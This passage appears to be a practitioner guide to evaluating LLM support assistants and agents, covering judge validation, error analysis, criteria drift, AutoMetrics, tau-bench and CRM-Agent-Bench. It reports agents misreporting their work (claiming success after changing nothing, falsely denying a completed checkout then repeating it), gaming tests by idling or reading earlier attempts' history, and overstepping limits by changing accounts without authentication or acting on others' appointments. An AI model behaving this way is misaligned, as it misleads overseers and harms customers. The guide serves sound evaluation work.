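Another method, PPI++, starts from the failure rate in the expert's labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on a larger set. It relies less on the judge as J falls, so it avoids the extreme swings. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true value. It also needs labels on a representative sample of each system's replies, so the shop couldn't simply use a test set with extra failures added.

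### One judge for each failure mode

hamel.dev calls asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error the most common mistake. A judge that checks only whether the assistant should have passed the customer to a human is easier to align with an expert than one that grades the whole conversation, and its verdict shows what to fix.

The correction formula gives another reason to use separate judges. Suppose a broad judge catches 95% of rude replies but only 40% of invented promises. If three quarters of the failures are rude replies, its TPR is 81%. After the shop fixes most of the rudeness, three quarters of the failures might be invented promises, and the same judge's TPR would fall to 54%. Separate judges would have kept their own rates of 95% and 40%, and the shop would have seen from the start that most invented promises were being missed.

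*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models as judges and found that the best one changed with the criterion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at judging whether a summary was grounded in its source, but among the weakest at judging whether it was complete. This supports choosing and validating a judge for each criterion. It is only indirect evidence that two narrow prompts work better than one broad prompt on the same model, because the study didn't compare them.

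Besides needing extra labels, narrow judges can together reject many good replies. If five judges each have a TNR of 95% and make their mistakes independently, a shop that requires every judge to pass a reply would reject about 23% of its good ones. Each judge therefore needs a higher TNR than it would need alone.

### Combining several judges

A panel of judges can correct for individual mistakes. If three judges each catch 80% of failures, a majority vote catches about 90% when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when they all miss the same failures.

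Li and colleagues tested several ways of combining their ten judges. For whether RAG answers were grounded in the retrieved text, they compared each method with human ratings using Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two sets of scores rank the answers:

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| All ten judges, with weights fitted to human ratings | 0.65 |
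| Panel chosen separately for each answer | 0.68 |

The plain average did worse than the best single judge, so adding weaker judges can make the result less accurate. The best method trains a small model to predict which judges will be reliable on each answer, based on features such as the answer's length and vocabulary. That training needs human ratings, and the method transferred only partly to subjects outside its training data. A panel therefore still needs to be validated for each new application. For the shop, a gain of 0.05 over one well-chosen judge may not justify running several models on every reply.

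A panel also can't correct a weakness that its members share. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, all seven judges were worse at noticing added certainty than added scope, even though they came from different companies. If the shop's assistant tends to turn "should arrive" into "will arrive", a vote among similar judges may miss the change, as one judge would. A few labelled examples from the returns specialist would show the problem.

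## Finding the tests an application needs from its own failures

A team that wants a judge for each failure mode first needs a list of them. It can derive some failure modes, such as refunds above the $100 limit, from written rules, but it can find the rest only by reading what the system did. Error analysis means reading traces, describing what went wrong and sorting the descriptions into failure modes. Its steps come from the way social scientists analyse interviews.

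### Reading, grouping and counting

hamel.dev suggests starting with about 100 traces that cover different users and tasks. A team can pick them at random, take a few from each cluster of similar conversations, or look for extremes such as very long sessions. It can also pick conversations that customers complained about, but that would miss a customer who was delighted with a refund the policy forbids. Every batch should therefore include some random traces.

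Before launch there are no real traces, so the team has to generate some. The shop could list a few ways conversations differ, such as the price of the item and the customer's mood, and write 20 combinations by hand. One might be an angry customer with a $180 item and no order number. A model then turns each combination into a message, and the team runs each message through the whole system. This can reveal failures but not how common they are.

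Someone who knows the product, such as the returns specialist, then writes a free-form note about what went wrong in each trace. The note describes only the problem, and finding the cause comes later. It can include problems the model didn't cause, such as a missing tracking link. When one error leads to others, noting the first is usually enough. If the search fetched the old 60-day policy, the wrong answer and wrong refund that followed are part of the same failure.

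A model could write these notes faster, but hamel.dev recommends doing at least the first 30 traces by hand, because early suggestions from a model can bias the reader. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), some qualitative researchers likewise argued that people who skip this step never become familiar with their data. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 1,000 errors that models had made on text and images, while people reviewed every change it proposed and did the final grouping. But those researchers could identify the errors from the correct answer to every question, whereas the shop's reader has to notice them first.

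The next step is to group the notes into failure modes and count the notes in each. A model can propose groups, but a person should check them. In an example from hamel.dev, a model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although one concerns stability and the other speed. A group is most useful when a single test could detect every failure in it.

A team stops reading when new traces no longer add or change a failure mode, a point social scientists call saturation. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of code repaired by agents, stopped after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new labels. This rule works for common failures but can miss rare ones. If those 100 traces are a random sample, a failure that occurs in 3% of all traces has about a 5% chance of being absent from them, and one that occurs in 1% has about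 a 37% chance. To find rare and serious failures, a team has to search for them deliberately.

### Three failure modes for the support assistant

Suppose the returns specialist reads 100 random traces and writes notes on eight of them:

| Trace | Note |
|---|---|
| 4 | Refunded $35 and only then asked who the customer was |
| 11 | "You'll have the money by Friday." We never say when |
| 17 | $180 headphones. Asked five questions about the box, then passed her to a colleague who asked them all again |
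| 23 | Says we pay return postage. Policy doesn't mention postage |
| 38 | Customer wanted a returns label. Assistant can't make one |
| 52 | $20 refund, no identity check |
| 61 | $240 claim, long questionnaire, then handover. Customer annoyed |
| 77 | Promises a free replacement if the kettle breaks again |

Trace 38 shows a missing feature, so it goes to the engineers and needs no evaluator. The other seven notes form three failure modes:

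| Failure mode | Traces | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without an earlier identity check | 4, 52 | Code finds each refund and looks for a successful identity check before it |
| Promise that the policy doesn't make | 11, 23, 77 | A judge reads the reply and the policy, and returns pass or fail |
| Late handover | 17, 61 | Code counts the questions asked after the price is known and before the handover |

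The counts are too small to rank the failure modes by frequency. Three cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, and two cases with 0.2% to 7%. The shop should probably deal with the identity-check failures first, because they can send money to the wrong person.

The tests also differ in how much work they take. The identity check needs only a few examples for each condition, such as a check that came too late or one that the customer failed. The judge needs the expert labels and validation described earlier. hamel.dev therefore advises fixing obvious gaps in the prompt first and building judges only for failures that persist. If adding one sentence to the prompt worked as well for the shop as it did in Vahid Mohammadi's pilot, the shop might not need the judge.

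Code can detect late handover because the trace records when the assistant looked up the price. The test set must also include claims below $100, where questions about the box may be necessary. Otherwise the assistant could pass by sending every customer to a human. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app, and needed test questions that called for a search as well as questions that didn't.

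### Criteria drift

The specialist might have accepted trace 17 at first, since the policy does require a handover for a $180 claim, and then changed their mind after reading trace 61. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. (Shreya Shankar, the study's first author, also co-teaches the course behind the hamel.dev advice.)

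The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write tests for LLM outputs. A model proposes criteria and writes several candidate tests for each one. The developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that agree best with those marks. Nine people who had built LLM products tried it for up to 40 minutes each. Most used a task the researchers supplied, which was to extract up to three well-known entities, but no hashtags, from each of 100 tweets.

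Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most were. Others disagreed about what the hashtag rule meant. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same test, which searched for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades.

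Adding a criterion after seeing a new failure is a kind of learning, but relaxing one because the model often violates it is more worrying. For example, a specialist who has read 50 responses promising money by Friday may start to find such promises acceptable.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stop changing with more time, because the criteria depend partly on which outputs people see. The study's sessions were too short to test this. Most participants were also grading outputs for somebody else's task, and a returns specialist might start with firmer standards.

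*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) studied people judging work in their own field. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three outputs. Ten lay users and five language models did the same. The experts' criteria drifted too, but much of the change was about presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer was before they saw the outputs, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. Their professional standards, such as a limit on added sugar in a recommended cereal, were often there from the start. But some late additions mattered. For example, one dietitian ruled out two diets only after an output had recommended them.

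Szymanski and colleagues ask whether some of this drift is overfitting, where people tailor their criteria to the particular outputs they see. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then review outputs later if there is time. hamel.dev advises against starting with a detailed rubric, because reviewers checking its items may overlook anything not on it. The 2024 study didn't test which criteria produce more reliable scores, so it can't show which advice is better.

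The shop's specialist can write down the $100 limit and the identity check before reading any traces, and should not relax them afterward. A rubric for everything else should remain a draft until the specialist has read some traces.

### Writing tests before a feature works

Criteria drift is a problem for eval-driven development, in which a team writes its tests first and then builds until the system passes them. Guidance on hamel.dev generally advises against the practice. Conventional software tends to fail in predictable ways, but a language model can fail in so many ways that a team that writes tests first will waste effort on errors that never occur.

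Anthropic recommends eval-driven development. Two engineers who read the same specification may disagree about an unusual case, and writing a test makes them agree on an answer. A team that waits to write tests may have to infer the intended behaviour from a live system. Anthropic also builds some features before models can perform them well, so that a rising test score shows when a new model is good enough. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* also favours eval-driven development and advises writing narrow tests at every stage.

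The two camps agree on much in practice. For a first test set, Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, including ones from the bug tracker and support queue. It also tells teams to read transcripts before trusting a score. hamel.dev makes an exception for constraints where success is known exactly, such as never mentioning a competitor. Under either approach, the shop could test its $100 limit before launch and would add the late-handover test after reading about annoyed customers.

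They disagree about planned features whose requirements are only partly known. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to handle exchanges. It knows what a correct exchange looks like in the database, with one item due back, another on its way and no money refunded, but it doesn't yet know what will annoy customers about the conversation. Twenty tasks that check the database would take little work to write and would help the engineers agree on the feature. A judge for the conversation would need labelled examples, and no real ones exist yet. The shop should write the database tests now and leave the judge until it has traces.

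DeepEval describes a stricter version, in which a team collects about 100 test cases, chooses three to five metrics and works until every metric passes. This is riskier because passing a fixed set of tests doesn't reveal failures outside it. hamel.dev says a 100% pass rate probably means the tests are too easy. All this advice comes from experience with products rather than from experiments, and OpenAI says there is not yet a definitive process for evaluating a particular company's workflow.

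### Ready-made scores for helpfulness and coherence

A ready-made quality score can rise while a product gets worse. Suppose the shop stops its assistant from promising money by Friday, and the assistant now says it doesn't know when the money will arrive. The new reply is more accurate, but a judge asked only about helpfulness may well prefer the old one. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* warns of a similar outcome, where a team releases a product because it scored well on helpfulness, but the score missed the failure users encountered. *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?* (2025), a page from hamel.dev, quotes the instructor Eleanor Berger, who says such scores can create "an illusion of confidence that is unjustified".

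Coherence scores have a different weakness, which is that they measure a rare failure. In *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, Yan estimates that a decent model produces ungrammatical or incoherent text perhaps once in 10,000 outputs. A shop that grades 1,000 conversations would probably find none, and every version of its assistant would get nearly the same score.

Jeffrey Ip, a co-founder of Confident AI, which makes DeepEval, defends generic metrics in *LLM Evaluation Metrics*. He argues that some metrics depend on how a system is built and others on what it is for, so any RAG system needs a faithfulness metric and any agent needs a task-completion metric, whatever its subject. He accepts that generic metrics aren't sufficient and recommends at least one custom metric for each use case.

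This argument works for faithfulness. A system that answers from documents can always contradict them, so a team knows about that failure mode before reading any traces. The argument doesn't support using helpfulness or coherence, which don't follow from any particular design. Even for faithfulness, it justifies only the choice of metric, and the judge that scores it may still miss rare unsupported statements.

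Ip also says that custom metrics shouldn't change at all if a team rebuilds its system for the same use case. That is true of the refund limit, which comes from the shop's policy, but less likely to be true of late handover, which the specialist discovered from this assistant's behavior. A rebuilt assistant might hand customers over promptly but annoy them in some new way that the old tests wouldn't detect.

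A generic metric's definition can still be useful, though the grader that applies it may need adapting. Yan reports good results from a classifier that checks whether a summary is consistent with its source. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random inconsistent summary as riskier than a random consistent one, was at first 0.56, close to chance. Further training on public examples raised it to 0.85.

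Even an inaccurate score can help a team choose which traces to read, a use endorsed on hamel.dev. Suppose 5% of all traces contain a failure, but 10% of the traces with the lowest helpfulness scores do. Reading 50 low-scoring traces would turn up about five failures, compared with two or three in a random 50. The score is far too inaccurate for release decisions, but when a team uses it to choose traces, a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read one.

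A manager who wants one number can use what hamel.dev calls a "pass all" rate, the share of test cases that pass every check. When it falls, the team can see which check is responsible. However, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that criteria found in outputs must combine into rules that cover every input before they can be used for scoring. The shop's identity and handover tests, for example, could conflict. If the assistant asks a customer with a $180 claim to prove their identity before the handover, the reply may pass one test and fail the other, so the shop has to decide whether the assistant should ask.

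### AutoMetrics

Error analysis takes an expert's time, so researchers have tried to automate the search for criteria. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, which lets a person choose the criteria, with SPADE, which selects them without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four tests caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, the two sets were equally accurate, and each caught only a third of the bad outputs.

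Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, start from human ratings instead, such as thumbs up or down, and look for metrics that predict them. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes 17 candidate judges for the task. Most of them check a single criterion or apply a rubric.
2. A search selects the 30 most relevant metrics from these candidates and a bank of 48 existing metrics.
3. A regression weights the metrics by how well they predict the human ratings, and keeps the best five.
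4. The software writes a report on the chosen metrics and their weights.

The regression has to work with few ratings and many overlapping metrics. It first puts all the metrics on a common scale, then looks for the weights w that maximise:

cov(Xw, y)²

X holds the metric scores, y holds the human ratings, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its correlation with the ratings. The software then removes any generated judge with a negative weight, since these judges were meant to give good outputs higher scores.

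Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. The table shows the ranking agreement (Kendall's tau) between each method's scores and people's responses. The LLM judge received the same instructions as the human raters. DnA-Eval has a model choose three qualities to grade and decide how much each should count. All the judges in the table used the model Qwen3 32B.

| Task | Best existing metric | LLM judge | DnA-Eval | AutoMetrics |
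|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.042 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.260 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics came first on every task, and also beat two trained baselines that aren't in the table. But its lead over the next-best method was about 0.01 on three of the five tasks, and was large only for product descriptions. (The paper reports that gain as 33.4%, but a rise from 0.272 to 0.382 is about 40%.) The result also depended on the judge model. With GPT-4o mini, AutoMetrics led on only three tasks, and its correlation on travel plans was −0.034.

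Even the best correlations are modest. Without ties, a tau of 0.38 would mean that the metric ordered about 69% of pairs the same way people did, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a correlation is a weak basis for passing or failing a single reply.

To find out how much each kind of metric contributed, Ryan and colleagues ran the method with only existing metrics, only generated ones, and both. The results come from the development data, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures above.

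| Task | Existing only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.238 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |
| Product descriptions | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
| Code suggestions | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| Travel plans | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |

Generated metrics did better on three tasks and existing ones on two. Existing metrics were most clearly better on chatbot helpfulness, a general quality that some of them were designed to measure. None was designed for product descriptions or travel plans, and adding existing metrics made the results on those tasks worse. Those tasks also had the fewest training examples (57 and 37), and the researchers suspect that some existing metrics matched the ratings by chance. This supports hamel.dev's warning about using ready-made scores for a new product with little feedback, but it doesn't justify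 rejecting them everywhere.

The method needs about 80 rated examples. Beyond that, more ratings brought little improvement on the three datasets where the researchers varied the number. With fewer than 80, the software uses only generated metrics by default. The chosen metrics were also less accurate when run with a model other than the one that produced them, so a team that changes its judge model should repeat the whole process.

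For the shop, who gives the ratings matters more than how many there are. A customer who receives a forbidden $180 refund will probably give a thumbs up, so metrics fitted to customers' votes could end up rewarding violations. Ratings from the returns specialist would avoid this, as long as the specialist sees the refund record as well as the conversation.

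## Checking whether an agent completed its task

A returns specialist who rates the support assistant needs to see the refund record because the assistant may misreport what it did. It can write "I've refunded your $40" whether or not a refund exists. The office agent that Grynets and colleagues tested sometimes claimed success after changing nothing. An agent can also report a real refund accurately but leave out that it issued the refund twice.

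A successful tool call doesn't show that an agent completed its task, since the call may change the wrong order or complete only one of several steps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated business environment called Thinkingbox and found that many failed runs ended normally after valid calls that had changed records. A test of task completion therefore has to examine the outcome, and sometimes the steps that led to it.

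### τ-bench and the final database

Later tests of task completion followed the design of τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, the agent gets a written policy, a database and tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, and will accept a cancellation and a new booking if the airline can't change the ticket. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The customer booked a basic economy ticket 21 hours ago, so the agent should refuse the change, cancel the ticket and book a new one to San Francisco. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with a target that the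 task's author prepared. Some tasks also require certain text in the agent's replies.

Comparing the final database with the correct one catches an agent that announces a new booking without making one, and it accepts any route to the right result. But an agent can also pass by doing nothing when the database should stay unchanged, such as when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stopped immediately would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Repeating the runs wouldn't expose the problem, because an idle agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k is the same for every k.

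The shop can close this gap by having each refusal produce a result that the check can detect. For the $180 headphones, the target should contain no refund and one handover to a human, so an assistant that does nothing would fail.

### Rules that the final database doesn't show

If the assistant refunds $35 before it checks the customer's identity, the final records may be the same as if it had checked first. Comparing databases would then miss the violation.

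In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) looked for such cases with AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check the trace against them. They examined 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule.

Many of these violations were minor. The agent often wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids, and it sometimes did arithmetic without the required calculator. AgentPex also flags departures from a plan that a model predicts for each task, which may include steps the policy doesn't mention. The 83% is therefore not an estimate of how often runs with perfect scores cause harm. But across all the runs in the study, another model, o4-mini, changed an account without the required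 authentication seven times, and a shop would want to know about each case.

Reading the trace can't replace checking the database, though. Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex's score for output rules to predict which runs had failed on τ²-bench, and it had a ROC-AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. At one cut-off, the score flagged only 48% of the failed runs.

### What became of τ-bench

τ²-bench, released in 2025, added telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can use tools too. In March 2026 the maintainers released τ³-bench and marked the original code as outdated. The new version includes voice calls and a banking domain where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a listing on a platform for running agent tests, gives 375 tasks in four domains.

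Success on the banking tasks still depends on whether the agent made the correct changes to a database. At release, the best model succeeded on about 25% of them. It reached 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so finding them was only part of the difficulty.

The τ³-bench release also corrected expected actions in the older tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections are not comparable. An expected outcome can be debatable even when it follows the policy as written. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight task after finding a loophole that gave the customer a better result. The customer would consider that a success, but the airline might not, and only the airline can decide which outcome its test should accept.

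### CRM-Agent-Bench and its six families of checks

CRM-Agent-Bench, which Banerjee and colleagues at Salesforce published in December 2026, grades an agent's outcome, steps and replies together. CRM stands for customer relationship management, the software in which companies keep customer records. The benchmark has 555 tasks in nine domains: retail, customer support, field service, IT service management, payments, travel, onboarding, sales, and marketing. All the records are synthetic, and every run starts from a fresh copy of them.

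GPT-5 mini simulates the customer. It receives only the agent's visible replies and writes each new message in response. The run stops when the simulated customer ends the conversation, or after 30 turns or 20 minutes.

Each task comes with a contract, which lists the checks that apply to it. The checks belong to six families:

| Family | Evidence | Tasks that use it | Possible check for the shop |
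|---|---|---|---|
| Required actions | Successful tool calls | 529 | The assistant issues a refund |
| Arguments | Values passed to the tools | 493 | The refund is $40, on the right order |
| Order | Sequence of the named calls | 164 | The identity check comes before the refund |
| Response | Visible replies, graded by a judge | 402 | The assistant tells the customer the amount |
| Target state | Records at the end | 180 | The order has exactly one refund |
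| Prohibitions | Attempted calls, their arguments and protected records | 165 | No refund on another customer's order |

Each check scores 1 or 0, and the result for the task is their product:

Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

An agent fails the task if it fails any check declared in the contract, even if its reply is good. Other checks have no effect. A required action counts as done only if the call succeeds, but attempting a forbidden action counts as a violation even if the call is rejected.

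Each added check makes a contract harder to meet, so a company that declares more checks may report a lower success rate for the same agent. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since an assistant that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. CRM-Agent-Bench gives no partial credit in its main score, but it records the result of every check.

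### Results for sixteen systems

Strict success, the share of tasks on which every declared check passed, ranged from 64.32% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano to 83.60% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The top eight systems scored within three percentage points of one another. Gemini beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks, which could easily be chance, but it also came first in two more rounds.

Customer support was the hardest domain for every system. Systems averaged 56% on it, compared with 77% on travel, the next hardest. Muse Glimmer 30B did best at customer support but ranked twelfth overall. Systems with equal totals could also fail different tasks. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 451 tasks, but of the 181 tasks that at least one of them failed, all three failed only 34.

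### The duplicated $15.50 checkout

In one payment task, an agent can pass most of its checks and still do the job wrong. The simulated customer wants to pay $15.50 through PayPal. The contract requires calls to process the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. The agent must also tell the customer that the purchase earned 155 points, and the final loyalty balance must be 155.

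Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all four calls correctly on its first turn and reported the 155 points. When the customer then asked for timestamps and other details that the tools hadn't returned, the agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier result. It later ran the whole checkout again, creating a second payment and awarding another 155 points.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required actions | Pass | All four calls occurred |
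| Arguments | Pass | The calls had the right values |
| Order | Pass | The four calls occurred in the right order |
| Response | Pass | The agent had reported 155 points for the transaction |
| Target state | Fail | The loyalty balance was 310 |

The judge missed the agent's false denial, and it couldn't detect the second payment because its input includes only the conversation. The state check marked the run as failed, but only because the task's author had listed the loyalty balance.

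A less complete contract can miss the same kind of mistake. Banerjee and colleagues replayed a run that made three $55 payments and sent one receipt. It passed every programmatic check because the contract didn't limit the number of payments. A human auditor rejected it because the agent made the last payment after being asked only for a receipt. The researchers also added an unrequested $1 transfer to a valid checkout. The altered checkout still passed because the contract didn't include the two account balances that changed.

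Comparing the whole final database with a target state, as τ-bench does, would catch the $1 transfer, but it may also fail an agent over a harmless difference, such as the wording of a note. The shop could instead list every record that changed during the run and fail the agent if the task doesn't allow one of those changes.

The duplicated checkout is an unusual case. In a later round with six systems, the target-state check failed in 50 of the 592 failed runs, but it was the only check to fail in just one. In the other 49, an action, argument or order check also failed. This doesn't make state checks redundant, because CRM-Agent-Bench declares a target state for only a third of its tasks and relies on required actions for almost all tasks.

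### Good replies in failed runs

The sixteen systems made 6,432 runs on the 402 tasks with a response check. The judge accepted 5,592 of the replies, but 650 of those runs failed another check. A team that graded only the replies would therefore have counted those 650 failures, about one in nine of the accepted runs, as successes.

Missing actions were the most common fault. In 508 of the 650 runs, the agent left out a required call or made it too few times. It used a wrong argument in 399 runs and broke a rule about the order of calls in 141, and some runs had more than one fault. In a similar case from the six-system round, GPT-5.5 took two payments, sent two receipts and awarded the right points, but never wrote the two required entries in the audit log, an omission that the company's accountants might notice but the customer would not.

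A lenient judge probably doesn't explain the gap. Three people rated a sample of 108 replies, with two people rating each reply. Of the 57 replies that the judge had passed, none was failed by both raters.

### Obeying the prohibitions and completing the task

In 2,640 runs of the 165 tasks with prohibitions, the agents obeyed every prohibition 91.2% of the time but met the whole contract only 66.8% of the time. In 644 runs, the agent obeyed every prohibition but failed elsewhere, such as by omitting a required action. On the 390 tasks without prohibitions, the agents met the whole contract 82.1% of the time.

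An agent can score well on prohibitions partly by doing little. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best score, 95.2%, but met the whole contract on only 59.4% of these tasks. It also made the fewest tool calls per task of the sixteen systems. The idle agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks would score 100% on prohibitions.

The software around the model also contributed to the 91.2%. The tested agents used a router that gave the model only the tools for one kind of job at a time. In 42.6% of runs on tasks that forbid particular calls or arguments, the router never offered the model a restricted tool. A company that gives its agent every tool at once may not get the same score.

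The 91.2% also doesn't cover every kind of violation. If the shop's assistant issued a refund without an identity check, a contract like these would probably record a missing action, not a broken prohibition. The shop should count both missing actions and broken prohibitions when it reports how often the assistant stayed within policy.

Prohibitions do catch attempts that don't change the database. In one field-service task, the simulated customer asks to move an appointment that belongs to someone else. Thirteen of the sixteen systems tried to release the appointment, and the tool rejected every attempt. A state check would have passed all thirteen, and the judge accepted the replies of twelve. The attempts matter because the same agent could do damage in a company whose tools don't check who owns an appointment.

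### What another company can reuse

The shop could take much of CRM-Agent-Bench's machinery without changing it, but it would have to supply nearly everything specific to returns:

| Component | What the shop can reuse | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Code for the six families | The checks for each task, with their expected values |
| Simulated customer | The program that holds the conversation | Each customer's goal, what they know and when they stop |
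| Environment | The reset procedure and the recording of tool calls | The tools, their refusals and the starting records |
| Prohibitions | Code that searches for forbidden calls and changes | The list of what this shop forbids |

If the tools already exist, adding a task means filling in a structured text file. A new kind of action also needs a working simulation of the tool, including when it rejects a request. The 555 contracts contain almost 3,000 separate requirements, more than five per task, so most of the work is deciding what each task should require. The database can be small. Thinkingbox's retail domain runs 98 tasks on 86 rows of data, with 33 tools and a 945-word policy.

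Each run has to start from the same records. If a $40 refund from the first run were still in the database, the second run might fail because the order had already been refunded, or pass even if the agent did nothing. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier attempts.

Average success rates transfer well from one simulated customer to another, but verdicts on individual tasks transfer less well. Banerjee and colleagues tested six systems with GPT-6 Luna as the customer and then with Claude Haiku 5.5. Average success changed by at most two percentage points, while 7% to 14% of individual verdicts changed. Part of that was ordinary variation, since repeating the runs with the same simulator changed 5% to 10% of verdicts.

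A simulator can also spoil a test if its instructions leave out something the customer would know. In an early trial, the simulated customer asked for an order's status, and the agent asked for a PIN. The simulator's instructions didn't contain one, so it made one up. The agent tried that PIN 18 times and ran out of time without reporting the order status, which it had already found. For the shop, the simulator's instructions should therefore include whatever the customer needs to pass the identity check.

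Before using a task, the shop should run a known correct solution from a fresh database to confirm that the task is possible. This run doesn't test the prohibitions, so the shop should also run a forbidden refund and confirm that the test fails.

### When the order of steps matters

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid sequences that the test's author didn't expect. The shop's assistant might look up the order and then the policy, or the policy first. A test that requires the sequence from one successful run would wrongly fail the other.

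Thinkingbox tests agents on 507 tasks without prescribing the steps they must take. An agent passes if its calls produce the right records without extra changes, and in only 30 tasks is its final reply also graded. The tests are still demanding. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and its pass^20 was 47.5%.

CRM-Agent-Bench's stricter contracts may sometimes fail an agent that took a valid alternative approach. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to check whether two products worked together. It searched for compatible products, but the contract required a search for incompatible ones. The judge accepted the reply, so the difference may not have mattered to the customer. But the judge couldn't see the tool results, so it could have missed a wrong answer.

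Banerjee and colleagues had an auditor review 16 runs without seeing the results of the programmatic checks. The checks had passed all eight runs that the auditor found acceptable. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers chose the runs deliberately and from only two domains, so the audit doesn't show how often the other contracts reject good work.

The order of an agent's steps still matters when an earlier step makes a later one permissible. An identity check after a refund can't prevent a payment to the wrong person, even if the final records look the same. CRM-Agent-Bench enforces the order of specific calls without prescribing the whole sequence, since it allows other calls between them. In a controlled test, extra balance lookups didn't affect the result, but a run with two required steps reversed failed even though its final balances were correct.

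A test that only looks for an identity check followed by a refund can miss a violation. If the assistant issues a refund, checks the customer's identity and then issues another refund, the test will pass the run even though the first refund came before the check. For each refund, the shop's own test instead looks for an earlier successful identity check for the same customer.

To decide whether a task needs a sequence check, a team can imagine swapping two steps while keeping the final records the same. If the swap creates no risk and breaks no rule, as with the order and policy lookups, the test should accept either sequence.

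## Turning an agent's permitted actions into tests

The shop requires an identity check before every refund. Its other rules limit the refund amount, the age of the purchase and whose orders the assistant may act on. To test whether the assistant follows these rules, the shop has to turn each one into an automated check, then write cases in which the assistant might break the rule.

### From a written policy to a list of cases

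An agent can act only through its tools, so test design starts with the list of tools. The support assistant can look up orders, search the policy, check a customer's identity, issue a refund and pass a case to a human. Refunds and handovers change something outside the conversation, so they need rules first. Lookups may need rules too, because the assistant could reveal another customer's address without changing any record.

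For each action that changes something, the shop answers four questions:

| Question | Issuing a refund | Passing a case to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it? | The customer who placed the order | Any customer |
| With which arguments? | That customer's order, and an amount that keeps the order's total refunds at or below $100 | The order and the reason |
| After which steps? | A successful identity check | Undecided, since the policy doesn't mention one |
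| In which state? | Unopened goods, bought no more than 30 days ago | A valid claim above $100 |

A limit belongs in the table even if the refund tool or the operating system enforces it, because a blocked attempt is still a violation.

The shop then writes a case on each side of every limit:

| Limit | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100.00 | $100.01 |
| Earlier refunds | $20 more on an order with $80 already refunded | $21 more on the same order |
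| Age of purchase | 30 days | 31 days |
| Identity | The check succeeds | The check fails |
| Ownership | The customer's own order | A neighbour's order |
| Condition | Unopened | Opened |

Each case outside a limit should break only one rule. If a customer who failed the identity check also claims $120, and the assistant issues no refund, the shop can't tell which rule the assistant followed. Six limits then need seven cases, one inside all the limits and six that each break one, whereas testing every combination would take 64. Cases inside the limits matter just as much, because an assistant that never issued a refund would never break a limit.

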